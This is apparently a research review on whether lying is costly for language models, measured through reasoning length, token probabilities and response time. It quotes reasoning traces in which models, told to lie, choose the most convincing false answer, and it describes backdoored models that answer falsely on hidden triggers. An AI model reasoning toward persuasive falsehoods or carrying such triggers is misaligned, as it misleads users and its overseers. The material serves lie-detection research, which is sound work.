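One explanation is that the model first finds the true answer and then has to reject it, as people are thought to do when they lie. In one GPT-OSS trace, the model writes "The correct answer is D. As liar, must give a false answer", then lists A, B and C as false and chooses A. Rejecting D takes only a sentence or two, but a model answering truthfully could stop after identifying D.

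The model may also use tokens choosing among three wrong options, where a correct answer leaves only one. In one trace, Gemma wrote "I will pick (A) arbitrarily, as long as it is factually incorrect", then considered the other two and settled on D. Sometimes it ranked the options, and in one case it called A "the strongest philosophical lie against the premise". In one trace, Qwen preferred the most plausible wrong answer because a liar should be convincing. Morales and colleagues consider that kind of reasoning the most relevant to deception, since it concerns what the reader will believe as well as what is false. But the model may also have been playing a role, because the prompt asked for a liar.

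A third possibility is that the models write more because they have to work out what the role requires. Qwen's response covered whether it should "lie about the answer choice" or whether the role-play constrained only the content. In the truth condition, it restated what a truth-teller does in just one line. The models also checked their answers against the role at the end. Gemma, for example, did this for option D, verifying whether it was really false before giving it, whereas a truth-teller would just output the letter.

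Finally, the instruction to lie conflicts with the models' training, which rewards honest and helpful answers. Qwen wrote that the liar instruction might be "a test to see if I break safety guidelines". This kind of reasoning is about whether lying is allowed, and it could disappear in a model trained without such rules. The researchers suggest testing models trained to be dishonest. If those models wrote no more for lies than for truths, the extra length would seem to come from going against honesty training rather than from producing a falsehood.

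Several of these explanations can apply to a single trace. The truth-indifferent role didn't require the model to reject the true answer or search for a false one, yet in two of the three models it lengthened the reasoning at least as much as the lie role did. That favours the explanations based on an odd role or a conflict with training. On analytic questions, however, Gemma produced 16.6 percent more reasoning in the lie condition than in the truth-indifferent one, which points the other way. Something about the lie role added length beyond what an unfamiliar role added, but a false answer alone can't account for the difference, because Gemma usually answered falsely in both conditions.

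### Does longer reasoning make models more honest?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models became more honest when they reasoned for longer, which seems at first to contradict the finding that lies come with longer reasoning.

The study gave models moral dilemmas with two options, one honest and one deceptive. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and that person can either credit the colleague or keep quiet. Choosing the honest option means losing something, such as a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers never told the models to lie or to be honest. They compared the probability of each option when the model had to answer immediately and when it first deliberated for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length.

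Models from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Olmo-3 families favoured the honest option in about 80 percent of cases when they answered immediately. Deliberation made honesty more likely, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made honesty more likely in Gemini 3 Flash, but the size of the reasoning budget made a negligible difference. Yuan and colleagues cite the opposite pattern in people, who tend to be more honest when they have to decide quickly.

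Morales and colleagues measured how much the model wrote when told to answer truthfully or falsely, whereas Yuan and colleagues roughly fixed the length and measured which answer the model preferred. The same model can therefore show both effects, writing more when told to lie and becoming less inclined to recommend a lie when told to write more.

A hypothetical example shows how mixing up the two could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas with one sentence of reasoning and chooses honesty in 80 of them. With 64 sentences, it chooses honesty in 90. At each setting, honest and deceptive answers follow the same amount of reasoning. But if all 200 answers were pooled, the honest ones would follow an average of 34 sentences and the deceptive ones 22. Deception would appear to involve less reasoning, but only because the model chose it less often when the experimenter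 set the longer length.

The studies also differ in their tasks. In the dilemmas, the model recommends an action, so choosing the deceptive option isn't the same as telling the user something false. There are also reasons for and against each option, whereas a model assigned the role of a liar has already been told which kind of answer to give.

Some details from the dilemmas fit the idea that false answers take longer to reach. Yuan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer, using cases in which deliberation had changed its immediate answer. Deceptive answers first appeared later in the reasoning than honest ones and took longer to become stable. The models also settled on a decision long before they stopped writing, so much of a trace's length may be unrelated to reaching the answer.

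Deceptive answers were also less stable. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new reply or adding random noise to the model's internal activity changed deceptive choices to honest ones more often than the reverse. The researchers propose that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal states, so further reasoning tends to return to it. To test this, they took pairs of reasoning traces that ended in the same choice and moved in small steps between the corresponding internal states. The results gave this explanation uneven support. In Gemma-3-12B, the model's confidence in its choice fell below 50 percent at some point on 31 of 192 paths between deceptive states and on none between honest states. In Qwen-3-4B, it fell below 50 percent only when the researchers also added noise.

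Morales and colleagues cite the study in support of their suggestion about trained honesty. If honesty is a stable default, a model told to lie may need more text to avoid returning to it. Longer traces in the lie condition should then end more often in a truthful answer, against the instruction, but they did not test this. A simple check would be to compare the length of successful lies with the length of the 2.5 to 3.7 percent of lie runs they excluded, which ended in truthful answers.

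The dilemmas also give a reason not to rely too heavily on trace excerpts. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict Gemma-3-27B's choices from its reasoning traces, cut off before the decision. Its predictions were right about 97 percent of the time for honest choices and about 53 percent for deceptive ones, where guessing would give 50. The traces averaged almost 1,000 words, and many read like balanced lists of pros and cons. In a second version, which also covered Qwen and Olmo, the researchers kept the first 1,000 words whether or not they revealed the decision. Accuracy on deceptive choices rose to between 70 and 81 percent but remained lower than on honest ones. A long trace can therefore fail to show why the model chose to deceive, although traces from the liar role, where the instruction supplies the reason, are usually more explicit.

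Models may also write longer reasoning when they deceive without being told to, according to an unplanned analysis in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025).

### Are the visible answers longer too?

There is little reason to expect true and false answers to short factual questions to differ much in length. Pacchiardi and colleagues observed that models' lies are similar in kind to the truth. For example, a lying model asked who developed Windows 95 names another company rather than a football team, and one company name is about as long as another.

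Open-ended answers leave more room for a difference in length. A 2024 hackathon project by Siddharth and Rakesh Bakkireddy may have been the first attempt to use that length as a sign of deception. They sent 300 prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo and compared the token count, response time and tokens per second of deceptive and ordinary replies, 1,200 in total. The deceptive replies took longer to arrive and differed in token use. Morales and colleagues report the direction of that difference, with GPT-3.5-turbo writing fewer tokens when it was deceptive.

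This is the opposite of the result for reasoning tokens, but the two don't conflict, because GPT-3.5-turbo is not a reasoning model and all its tokens belonged to the visible reply. A lie might be shorter because the model leaves out the background and explanation it would normally add to a true answer. The shorter replies also took longer, which is odd because fewer tokens normally need less time. A server delay could be responsible, but a hackathon leaves little time to check for this. The model is now several generations old, so the project is mainly of historical interest.

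Newer evidence on visible length comes from answers that are false by mistake rather than by instruction. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the lengths of correct and incorrect answers while evaluating methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Incorrect answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. In many cases, length alone identified incorrect answers as well as much more complicated methods did.

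These results may not apply to lies. A model that lacks the answer may ramble or list several possibilities, while a model told to answer falsely has the correct answer and can state a false one briefly. Length can also cause errors, because each added claim may be wrong. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and any tendency to mark long answers down would exaggerate the link between length and error.

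*Beyond Belief* (2026) comes closer to instructed falsehood, but it compares wording, not overall length. The study used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT to write texts on five topics, some from neutral prompts and some from prompts that asked for misinformation. The misinformation was vaguer, with phrases like "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months", while the neutral texts more often gave names, numbers and dates that a reader could check. The misinformation also used shorter words in nearly every combination of model and topic. The average difference ranged from 0.18 to 1.08 characters per word and was statistically significant in nine of ten comparisons.

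Shorter, more common words usually need fewer tokens, so a false text could have as many words as a true one but a lower token count. The neutral and misinformation prompts also asked for different kinds of text, so some of the vagueness may come from the style of a rumour or a social media post. A cleaner test would ask a model the same open-ended questions in the truth and lie conditions and count both words and tokens. It would also need to count disclaimers separately, because a warning that the answer is false lengthens the reply without lengthening the false answer itself.

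## Are false answers less probable than true ones?

When a question has many possible false answers, each is usually less probable than the true one, because the false answers share the probability between them. It is less clear whether falsehood itself lowers an answer's probability. In the closest measurements so far, from 2026, an instruction to answer falsely made two models' text slightly less predictable on one set of questions and a third model's text slightly more predictable.

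### How to score an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers normally add the logarithms instead, as *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) does for whole sentences:

log P(answer | prompt) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The surprisal of the answer is the negative of this sum.

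Every extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so long answers tend to have low scores whether or not they are true. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum by T. Perplexity, the measure in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020), is a version of this. But normalisation can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose a lying model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.20 and gives the three tokens of "New York City" probabilities of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99. "New York City" is less likely, at 0.089, and its surprisal is 2.42 nats, compared with 1.61 for "Rome". But its surprisal per token is only 0.81 nats, so it appears more likely after normalisation.

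Averaging surprisal over tokens also hides where the unlikely token is. If a 20-token sentence contains one false word with a probability of 0.10 and every other token has a probability of 0.95, the false word has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, but the average for the sentence is 0.16. If that word also had a probability of 0.95, the average would be 0.05. A score for "New York" also covers every reply that begins with those words, including "New York City", unless it includes the probability of the token that ends the reply.

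Entropy describes the whole distribution instead of one answer:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible tokens or answers. Entropy is the average surprisal of what the model would write, so it is low when one outcome dominates, whichever outcome that is. A model that is sure to write "Lyon" has the same entropy as one that is sure to write "Paris". *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models can produce confident nonsense with low entropy, and that a trained refusal such as "I don't know" can look the same as a confident correct answer.

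### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Whether a false answer is less probable than the true one depends on the prompt. In an invented example, a model is asked for the capital of France. When instructed to be truthful, it assigns Paris a probability of 0.95. When instructed to answer falsely, it assigns 0.40 to Lyon, 0.25 to Marseille, 0.20 to London, 0.05 to Paris and 0.10 to all other answers combined. Under a neutral prompt that just asks the question, it assigns 0.97 to Paris and 0.002 to Lyon.

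| What the experimenter scores | Result in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer under the neutral prompt | Lyon: 6.2 nats; Paris: 0.03 | How unusual the lie would be without an instruction |
| Each answer under its own instruction | Lyon: 0.92 nats; Paris: 0.05 | The cost of falsehood in likelihood |
| The true answer under the false instruction | Paris: probability 0.05 | How often the model fails to comply |

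The result under the neutral prompt follows almost automatically from how researchers choose questions. If they keep only questions that the model answers correctly at temperature zero, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did, and the answers are single tokens, the true answer must be more probable than any false one under that prompt. A large gap confirms that the model can answer correctly but doesn't indicate what happens when it lies.

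Scoring each answer under its own instruction matches how earlier experiments compared token counts. In the example, the log-probability of the most likely lie is about 0.9 nats lower than that of the truth. The last comparison concerns compliance, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define how readily a model lies.

Much of the research on truth and likelihood scores statements without any instruction to lie. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* proposed that false claims would be harder to predict for a model that had just read relevant evidence. But false statements are not always less probable. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that for some sets of negated statements, LLaMA-2-70B tended to give the false ones higher probabilities. The correlation between truth and log-probability was −0.63 for the set about cities and −0.89 for the set about translations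 from Spanish. For example, the true statement that "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" is improbable because few texts would contain both words, while the false statement that "nariz" does not mean "nose" contains a much more familiar pair.

Two papers use comparisons that can reduce the effect of wording on probability. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a bare question mark, which gives less credit to answers that are probable whatever the question. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) places the same statement after openings such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". Because the scored words are identical, any difference in their probability must come from the opening.

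A prompt can also make the false answer more likely than the true one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note that honest statements are often much more likely than dishonest ones in chat models, because of honesty training. They reversed this by showing a model several questions with wrong answers, together with a scoring rule that rewarded false answers. The model was then more likely to answer the next question incorrectly than correctly. In the invented example, "Lyon" is also more probable than "Paris" under the false instruction, by a factor of eight.

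### One truth and many falsehoods

The 0.9-nat gap in surprisal in the example comes entirely from dividing a probability of 0.95 among several false cities, not from lower confidence in lying than in telling the truth. The model answers truthfully with a probability of 0.95 under one instruction and falsely with a probability of 0.95 under the other, so the surprisal of giving *some* false answer is 0.05 nats, the same as for "Paris".

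Entropy leads to the same conclusion. With all the unnamed answers counted as one, entropy is 0.20 nats under the truthful instruction and 1.42 under the false one. Of those 1.42 nats, 0.20 come from uncertainty about whether the answer will be true or false, the same amount as under the truthful instruction. The other 1.22 come from uncertainty about which false answer the model will choose.

A formula in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how strong this effect can be even without an instruction to lie. It describes texts that are truthful with probability ρ and otherwise give random answers from a set of |A| possibilities. For a model that can't tell which kind of text it is reading, the best predictions are

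P(true answer) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

P(each false answer) = (1 − ρ)/|A|

If half the texts give the true answer and the other half give one of 100 possible answers at random, including the true one, the true answer has a probability of 0.505 and each false answer 0.005. The true answer is 101 times as probable as any particular false one, although the 99 false answers together have a probability of 0.495.

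If a model complies equally well with both instructions and spreads its lies evenly over k false answers, the gap in log probability between a lie and the truth is ln k. The gap is zero for a question with one false option, 1.1 nats with three, and 4.6 nats with a hundred. A four-option test like the one Morales and colleagues used could therefore show a gap of 1.1 nats even if lying and telling the truth differed in no other way.

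An experimenter can avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the false answers, or by asking questions that have only one false answer. But the second solution works only if the reply contains only the answer. In one example from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B had to say whether Bishkek is the name of a city. Its honest reply added that Bishkek is the capital of Kyrgyzstan, and its false reply added that Bishkek is a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The question had only two possible answers, but the model could have invented any number of things for Bishkek to be, and the probability of the whole reply would also depend on which one it chose.

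### Why the first token can mislead

Campbell and colleagues had a different problem in their 2023 true-or-false test, which compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. A model that lied consistently would give the wrong word the higher probability for both true and false statements. Without a prepared opening, however, LLaMA-2 favoured "False" for both under most of their lying prompts, so it appeared to lie about true statements and answer honestly about false ones.

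This happened because the model put filler words before "true" more often than before "false". The first token was then filler, so "True" had a low probability at that position even though it came later. The measured difference came from phrasing but looked like a difference in honesty.

Campbell and colleagues reduced this bias with prepared openings such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", which leaves "True" or "False" as the natural next word.

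A fixed opening can affect the answer as well as its position, and the model might never have written those words itself. Another opening from the same experiment has the model say that it can follow the user's instructions, which may make it more willing to lie. The opening should at least be identical in the truth and lie conditions. Using equal numbers of true and false statements also helps, because "True" is then the lie as often as "False" is, so a general preference for one of them cancels out.

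The combined probability of the two words also matters. If "False" has a probability of 0.06, "True" 0.02 and "That's" 0.90, then "False" is three times as likely as "True", but the comparison covers only 8 percent of the total probability. Campbell and colleagues recorded how often both words had too little probability because other words took most of it.

### What the 2026 measurements found

Morales and colleagues recorded the length, timing and text of each reply, but no probabilities. The closest direct evidence comes from Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*. They gave three reasoning models the same questions under a neutral prompt and under three instructions to answer incorrectly. One instruction asked for a plain falsehood, another for a falsehood that seemed honest, and the third for one stated with the greatest possible certainty.

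The most controlled questions were 100 ethically charged scenarios with two options each, so the model did not have many falsehoods to choose from. In one, a doctor in a crowded emergency room has to choose between treating patients by medical urgency and saving a famous scientist first. However, the "incorrect" option is mainly the unethical one, so these are not simple factual questions.

The researchers saved the probability of each token the model wrote and averaged these probabilities over the reply. This method gives less weight to very unlikely tokens than averaging log-probabilities does. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 average 0.50, but averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a probability gives about 0.10.

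| Model | Whole reply, neutral | Whole reply, plain falsehood | Answer only, neutral | Answer only, plain falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.973 | 0.853 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.736 | 0.689 | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.672 | 0.656 | 0.942 | 0.946 |

Over the whole reply, including the reasoning, the instruction lowered the average token probability in GPT-OSS and GLM and raised it in Qwen. Entropy rose by 0.155 nats per token in GPT-OSS and 0.042 in GLM, and fell by 0.135 in Qwen. All of these changes were statistically significant. On two other sets of 300 and 334 questions, an instruction to give a believable falsehood again lowered GPT-OSS's average token probability, by 0.044 and 0.030. It changed the averages for Qwen and GLM by at most 0.012. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and is not a shared sign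 of deception.

The replies under the plain-falsehood instruction were also longer, by 16 percent for Qwen, 37 percent for GPT-OSS and 40 percent for GLM. This fits the earlier finding that models write more when they lie, but it makes the probabilities harder to compare, because the two averages cover different text. The extra text might be more or less predictable for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true.

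The average probability of Qwen's final answer fell from 0.973 to 0.853 under the falsehood instruction, although its reply as a whole became more predictable. The probability hardly changed for the other two models. Qwen may have favored the false option less strongly, or it may have worded its answer differently. The averages also include replies that didn't follow the instruction, and the model monitoring Qwen classified only 89 percent of its replies as deceptive. The researchers could locate the answer in 94 percent of Qwen's neutral replies but only 82 percent of its replies under the falsehood instruction, so the two groups may not be comparable.

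Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's first name or a morning timestamp. The prompts contained no instruction to lie. In five of six combinations of model and trigger, the average token probability was 0.03 to 0.13 lower when the model answered falsely than when it answered correctly without the trigger. In the sixth, it was almost identical. This result is more consistent than the one for instructed falsehoods. But the averages again cover the entire reply, including the model's ratings of its own confidence, so the false answer itself may not have been less probable.

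*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* uses a method that would suit a direct test of this question. The researchers collected about 5,000 replies from each of four models, which were instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. They ran each finished reply back through the model that wrote it, with the original instruction in place, and recorded the probability of every token. They then calculated eight statistics, including the average and lowest log-probability, the average and highest entropy, and the log-probability of the token that ends the reply. The lowest log-probability can reveal a single unlikely word that the average would hide. The researchers' purpose was to train classifiers to recognise lies, not to measure the average difference in probability between false and true answers.

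Some work uses log-probabilities without measuring the probability of the lie itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, test a "logprob" lie detector that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in its answers. The detector's success would show that lying affects what a model says next, but not that the lie was improbable.

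### Scoring an answer after reasoning

A reasoning model often settles on its answer before the visible reply begins. If the reasoning ends with a decision to say "Lyon", the probability of "Lyon" in the reply may be 0.99. That figure is conditional on one particular piece of reasoning. The probability of the answer given only the prompt is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

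P(answer | prompt) = average of P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "Lyon" in 40 of 100 runs and to other cities in the rest. The surprisal of "Lyon" is about 0.01 nats given the reasoning before it, but 0.92 nats, as in the earlier example, when calculated from its frequency over all 100 runs. The model chose the city during its reasoning, so scoring the visible answer after that reasoning doesn't measure the choice.

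This could explain why GPT-OSS's answers had an average probability of about 0.97 whether or not it was told to answer falsely. To find the probability of an answer given only the prompt, an experimenter has to sample the reasoning many times. Scoring the reasoning along with the answer is not a substitute, because the surprisal of the reasoning mostly reflects how the model words its thoughts.

### Other reasons for a gap

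A model can split the probability of one answer among several wordings. A truthful model might give "United States" 0.50, "USA" 0.30 and "America" 0.15. The most likely wording has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, but the three combined have a surprisal of only 0.05 nats. If the false answer is a country with one common name, comparing single wordings could make the true answer look less probable than the false one. Listing the acceptable wordings in advance and adding their probabilities solves this problem.

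Multiple-choice letters avoid this problem, because each answer is one token. But a model may give some letters higher probability than others regardless of what they stand for. If the correct option is often A and the model tends to choose A, the true answer will look more probable than it should. The experimenter can put each answer in every position and average the results.

A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Chat training can weaken this relationship by concentrating probability on the preferred kind of reply. Calibration in this sense does not apply in the lie condition, where the model is supposed to give wrong answers a high probability. The probability measures how likely the model is to write an answer rather than its confidence that the answer is true.

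Further training can also shift the probabilities of all kinds of text. Asad and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to prefer unethical options and found that its replies became shorter and had lower entropy under every instruction they compared. On the two-option scenarios, its average token probability under the neutral prompt was 0.677, up from 0.631 in the original model. The instruction to give a plain falsehood produced a smaller change. A difference in nats between two models therefore doesn't show that lying lowers probability more in one of them, unless each model's false answers are compared with its own truthful ones.

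Formatting can have an even larger effect. Chat models take input with markers that separate the instruction, the question and the reply. As a check, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* scored 100 replies per model with the correct markers and with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong markers lowered the average log-probability by 0.84 nats per token in Llama, 1.72 in Qwen and 3.26 in Gemma, but only 0.15 in Mistral. Making this mistake in only one condition could create a gap between conditions larger than the 0.9 nats in the invented example.

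Scores can vary between runs even when the text is identical, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests a server is processing together. The differences are normally small, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, after which the replies may diverge. Running the same finished reply through the model several times measures this variation.

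### Who can see the probabilities?

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can compute the probability of any answer under any prompt, including a lie that the model didn't generate. Users of a company's interface are limited to the probabilities it returns. OpenAI and DeepSeek offered log-probabilities through their chat interfaces in 2025, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). A company may offer them for only some of its models, so an experimenter has to check the documentation for the exact model.

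An interface may return probabilities only for the tokens the model wrote and a few alternatives. That is often enough to score the chosen answer, but in the lie condition the true answer may be missing from the list. The missing probabilities also make entropy hard to measure. *Certain but not Probable?* assigns all the missing probability to a single "other" token, which tends to make the entropy estimate too low. In the invented example, counting the unnamed answers as one gives an entropy of 1.42 nats. If they were ten cities with a probability of 0.01 each, the correct figure would be 1.65.

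Withheld reasoning is a further obstacle, because an outsider who can't see it can't run it back through the model or work out how much it had already determined the answer. But even when an interface returns no probabilities, an experimenter can ask the same question many times and count the answers. In 1,000 runs, an answer with a probability of 0.05 should appear about 50 times, with a standard error of about 7. The counts include the effect of hidden reasoning and are easy to add up across all the false answers. They reveal little about answers so rare that they may not appear in any run.

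## Can response time reveal the cost?

Anyone who can send a chat model a question can time its reply, even when the company withholds the model's reasoning and probabilities. On a machine the experimenter controls, response time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens generated, so a model that writes three times as much before a lie should take roughly three times as long. Commercial services add other delays, which make response time a less accurate measure of token count. If the model has no hidden reasoning, the first word of a lie should take almost the same time to appear as the first word of a truthful answer.

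### The parts of a response time

A request to a hosted model travels over the network and may wait in a queue. The server then runs prefill on the prompt and decodes the reply one token at a time. If the model has hidden reasoning, all of it comes before the first token the user sees. The delay up to that token is

time to first visible token = N + Q + P/s + R/v + 1/v

where N is the network delay in both directions, Q the wait in the queue, P the number of prompt tokens, s the prefill speed, R the number of hidden reasoning tokens and v the decoding speed. Both speeds are in tokens per second. The last term is the time needed to write the first visible token. A visible answer of A tokens takes a further (A − 1)/v to finish.

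Some interfaces display the reasoning as the model writes it. The first token to arrive is then a reasoning token, so the time to first token excludes R/v. The same model could have a time to first token of half a second or half a minute on the same question, depending on whether the interface displays the reasoning.

Morales and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on Groq, whose *API Reference* includes a sample timing record from a smaller model. The request waited 37 milliseconds in the queue, about 55 times as long as the 0.7 milliseconds needed for prefill of its 18 tokens. Decoding 556 tokens took 463 milliseconds. The record's "total time" of 464 milliseconds includes only prefill and decoding, while a time measured by the user would also include the queue and the network.

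Suppose a server prefills 5,000 tokens a second and decodes 100. An instruction that leads the model to write 300 extra reasoning tokens adds 3 seconds, while one that is 10 tokens longer adds 2 milliseconds. Without hidden reasoning, R is zero in both conditions, and those 2 milliseconds are the only direct effect on the time to first visible token. Falsehood doesn't cause this delay, since 10 extra tokens asking for a true answer would add the same amount. In the experiment by Morales and colleagues, the truth and lie instructions were almost equally long, but the truth-indifferent instruction had seven more words, which would add a millisecond or two at this speed.

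Two milliseconds would also be very hard to detect. The number of requests needed in each condition is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

where δ is the difference in time and σ the standard deviation of the times. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the formula gives about 157,000 requests per condition. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent and that nothing else differs between the conditions. Over 314,000 requests, a server's load would drift by far more than 2 milliseconds.

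A difference in reasoning length is much easier to detect. Even if variation in the number of reasoning tokens raises the standard deviation of response time to 3 seconds, detecting a 3-second gap takes only about 16 requests per condition.

The length of the visible answer can also affect the time to completion. At 100 tokens a second, the three tokens of "New York City" take 20 milliseconds longer to generate than the one token of "Paris", ten times the effect of the longer instruction. Experimenters who time whole replies therefore have to allow for answer length, even if the model does no reasoning.

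### How closely time follows token count

Morales and colleagues timed each response from sending the prompt to the end of the output, and compared this time with the number of reasoning tokens. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) had made a similar comparison in *Time Will Tell* to show that an eavesdropper could learn private information from the timing of encrypted replies.

| Study | Model | Where it ran | Correlation of time with token count |
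|---|---|---|---|
| Morales and colleagues | Qwen-3.5-9b | Local machine | above 0.999 |
| Morales and colleagues | Gemma-4-e4b | Local machine | 0.972 |
| Morales and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Groq | 0.783 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four open models | Local machine | 0.987 to 1.000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.370 |

The local results match the formula. When a machine handles one request at a time, the network and queue terms disappear, prefill is short, and decoding takes almost all the time.

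The results for the two hosted models are harder to compare. Morales and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which measures how consistently longer replies take more time, while Zhang and colleagues used Pearson's, which measures how closely the relationship between length and time fits a straight line. The models, companies and years also differed. A correlation also depends on the range of lengths, and GPT-OSS's very long traces would make the relationship easier to see. The gap between 0.783 and 0.370 therefore doesn't show that Groq's service was steadier than OpenAI's.

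Morales and colleagues report token counts for each condition but not response times. Qwen wrote about three times as many reasoning tokens when lying, and ranking its responses by time gave almost the same order as ranking them by token count, so its lies must usually have taken longer. This inference rests on the correlation and is less secure for GPT-OSS.

When response time correlates weakly with token count, detecting a real difference from timing takes more requests. If server noise is unrelated to the condition, using times instead of token counts multiplies the number of requests needed by roughly 1/r², where r is the correlation between the two within each condition. An effect that takes 100 requests to detect from token counts would take about 103 from response times at a correlation of 0.987 and about 730 at 0.370. Timing the reply is a poor substitute where a company reports the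 exact number of reasoning tokens, as OpenAI does. Morales and colleagues suggest timing for cases in which the count is unavailable.

Zhang and colleagues looked into why GPT-4o's response times were so noisy. With outliers removed, the network delay varied by about 30 percent, while the time per output token varied more than twofold. Most of the variation arose on the server, so a faster internet connection would not have solved the problem.

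One group of researchers reduced the noise in response times by sending their own test requests every minute. They used the median of five measurements within a five-minute window to estimate the delay before the first token and the time for each later token. With these estimates, they converted the time of the target reply into an approximate token count. The replies came from tasks with two possible classes, such as sentiment, where the model's explanation tended to be longer for one class than for the other. They identified GPT-4o's class correctly about 87 percent of the time with exact token counts and about 75 percent with timing alone. An experimenter studying lies could use the same kind of test request to correct for a busy server.

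Better still is to record both time and token count, and to fit

completion time = fixed delay + tokens/speed + remainder

to all the replies together. The fit separates two questions. If lies take longer only because they have more tokens, the remainder should be the same in both conditions. If lies are still slower at equal length, something other than length is slowing them, and the experimenter should suspect the server before the model. Neither Morales nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test.

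The 2024 hackathon result on GPT-3.5-turbo, summarised in *Finding Deception in Language Models* (Kran and Vaidheeswaran, 2024), needs this check. By the formula, shorter replies without hidden reasoning can take longer only if the prompt is longer, decoding is slower, or the request waits somewhere. The team may, for example, have sent the deceptive prompts at a busier time of day. The project is the only direct comparison in this literature of response times for deceptive and ordinary replies, but it does not show that deception took the model more work.

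### Why predictable text can arrive sooner

Decoding speed can also depend on what the model is writing. In ordinary decoding, each token requires a full run of the large model, however obvious the token is. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proposed a way to produce several tokens per run. It works as follows:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, for example four.
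2. The large model calculates its own probabilities at all of those positions in a single run, which takes about as long as producing one token.
3. Software goes through the draft from left to right. It keeps a token if the large model considers it at least as probable as the small model did. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q, where p is the large model's probability for that token and q the small model's.
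4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from an adjusted version of the large model's distribution. If it keeps the whole draft, it samples one extra token from the large model.

Every run of the large model therefore produces at least one token and, with a draft of four, at most five. The adjustment in the last step gives the text exactly the same distribution as it would have without the small model, so speculative decoding changes how quickly tokens arrive but not their average number or how likely each one is.

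If each drafted token has the same chance a of being kept, and the small model drafts g tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per run is

(1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a)

With g = 4, this comes to about 3.4 tokens when a is 0.8 and 2.3 when a is 0.6. Suppose a run of the large model takes 10 milliseconds and each drafted token takes half a millisecond, so a complete cycle takes 12 milliseconds. A passage of 300 tokens then takes about 1.07 seconds at the higher acceptance rate and 1.56 at the lower one. The slower passage takes nearly half a second longer because the small model predicted it less well, so low likelihood can cause delay without any deliberation.

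Response time reflects a token's probability only indirectly, because the acceptance rate depends on how well the small model that drafts tokens agrees with the large model that checks them. The chance of keeping a drafted token is the overlap between the two models' distributions, found by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible token and adding these up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large model told to lie about the capital of France gives Lyon a probability of 0.40, Marseille 0.25, London 0.20, Paris 0.05 and all other answers 0.10. If the small model has the same probabilities, the software keeps every draft, even though no answer has a probability above 0.40. If the small model follows the instruction less reliably and gives Paris 0.60, Lyon 0.15, Marseille 0.10 and London 0.05, with the other answers unchanged, the overlap falls to 0.45. An instruction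 to lie could therefore slow decoding because the small model is worse at following it.

A more spread-out distribution tends to lower the acceptance rate in practice. Leviathan and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter translation model with a 77-million-parameter drafter. The acceptance rate was 0.75 when the large model always chose its most probable token and 0.62 when it sampled at random. Most of their other pairs of neural models showed the same pattern, though in the smallest pair the rates were almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.89. If a lie role makes a model's reasoning less predictable, each token of that reasoning may take longer to arrive. But the reasoning could also arrive faster, for instance if the model keeps restating the question and the options, which are easy to draft. A lie role could also slow some models and speed up others, since it made some more predictable and others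 less so in the 2026 probability measurements.

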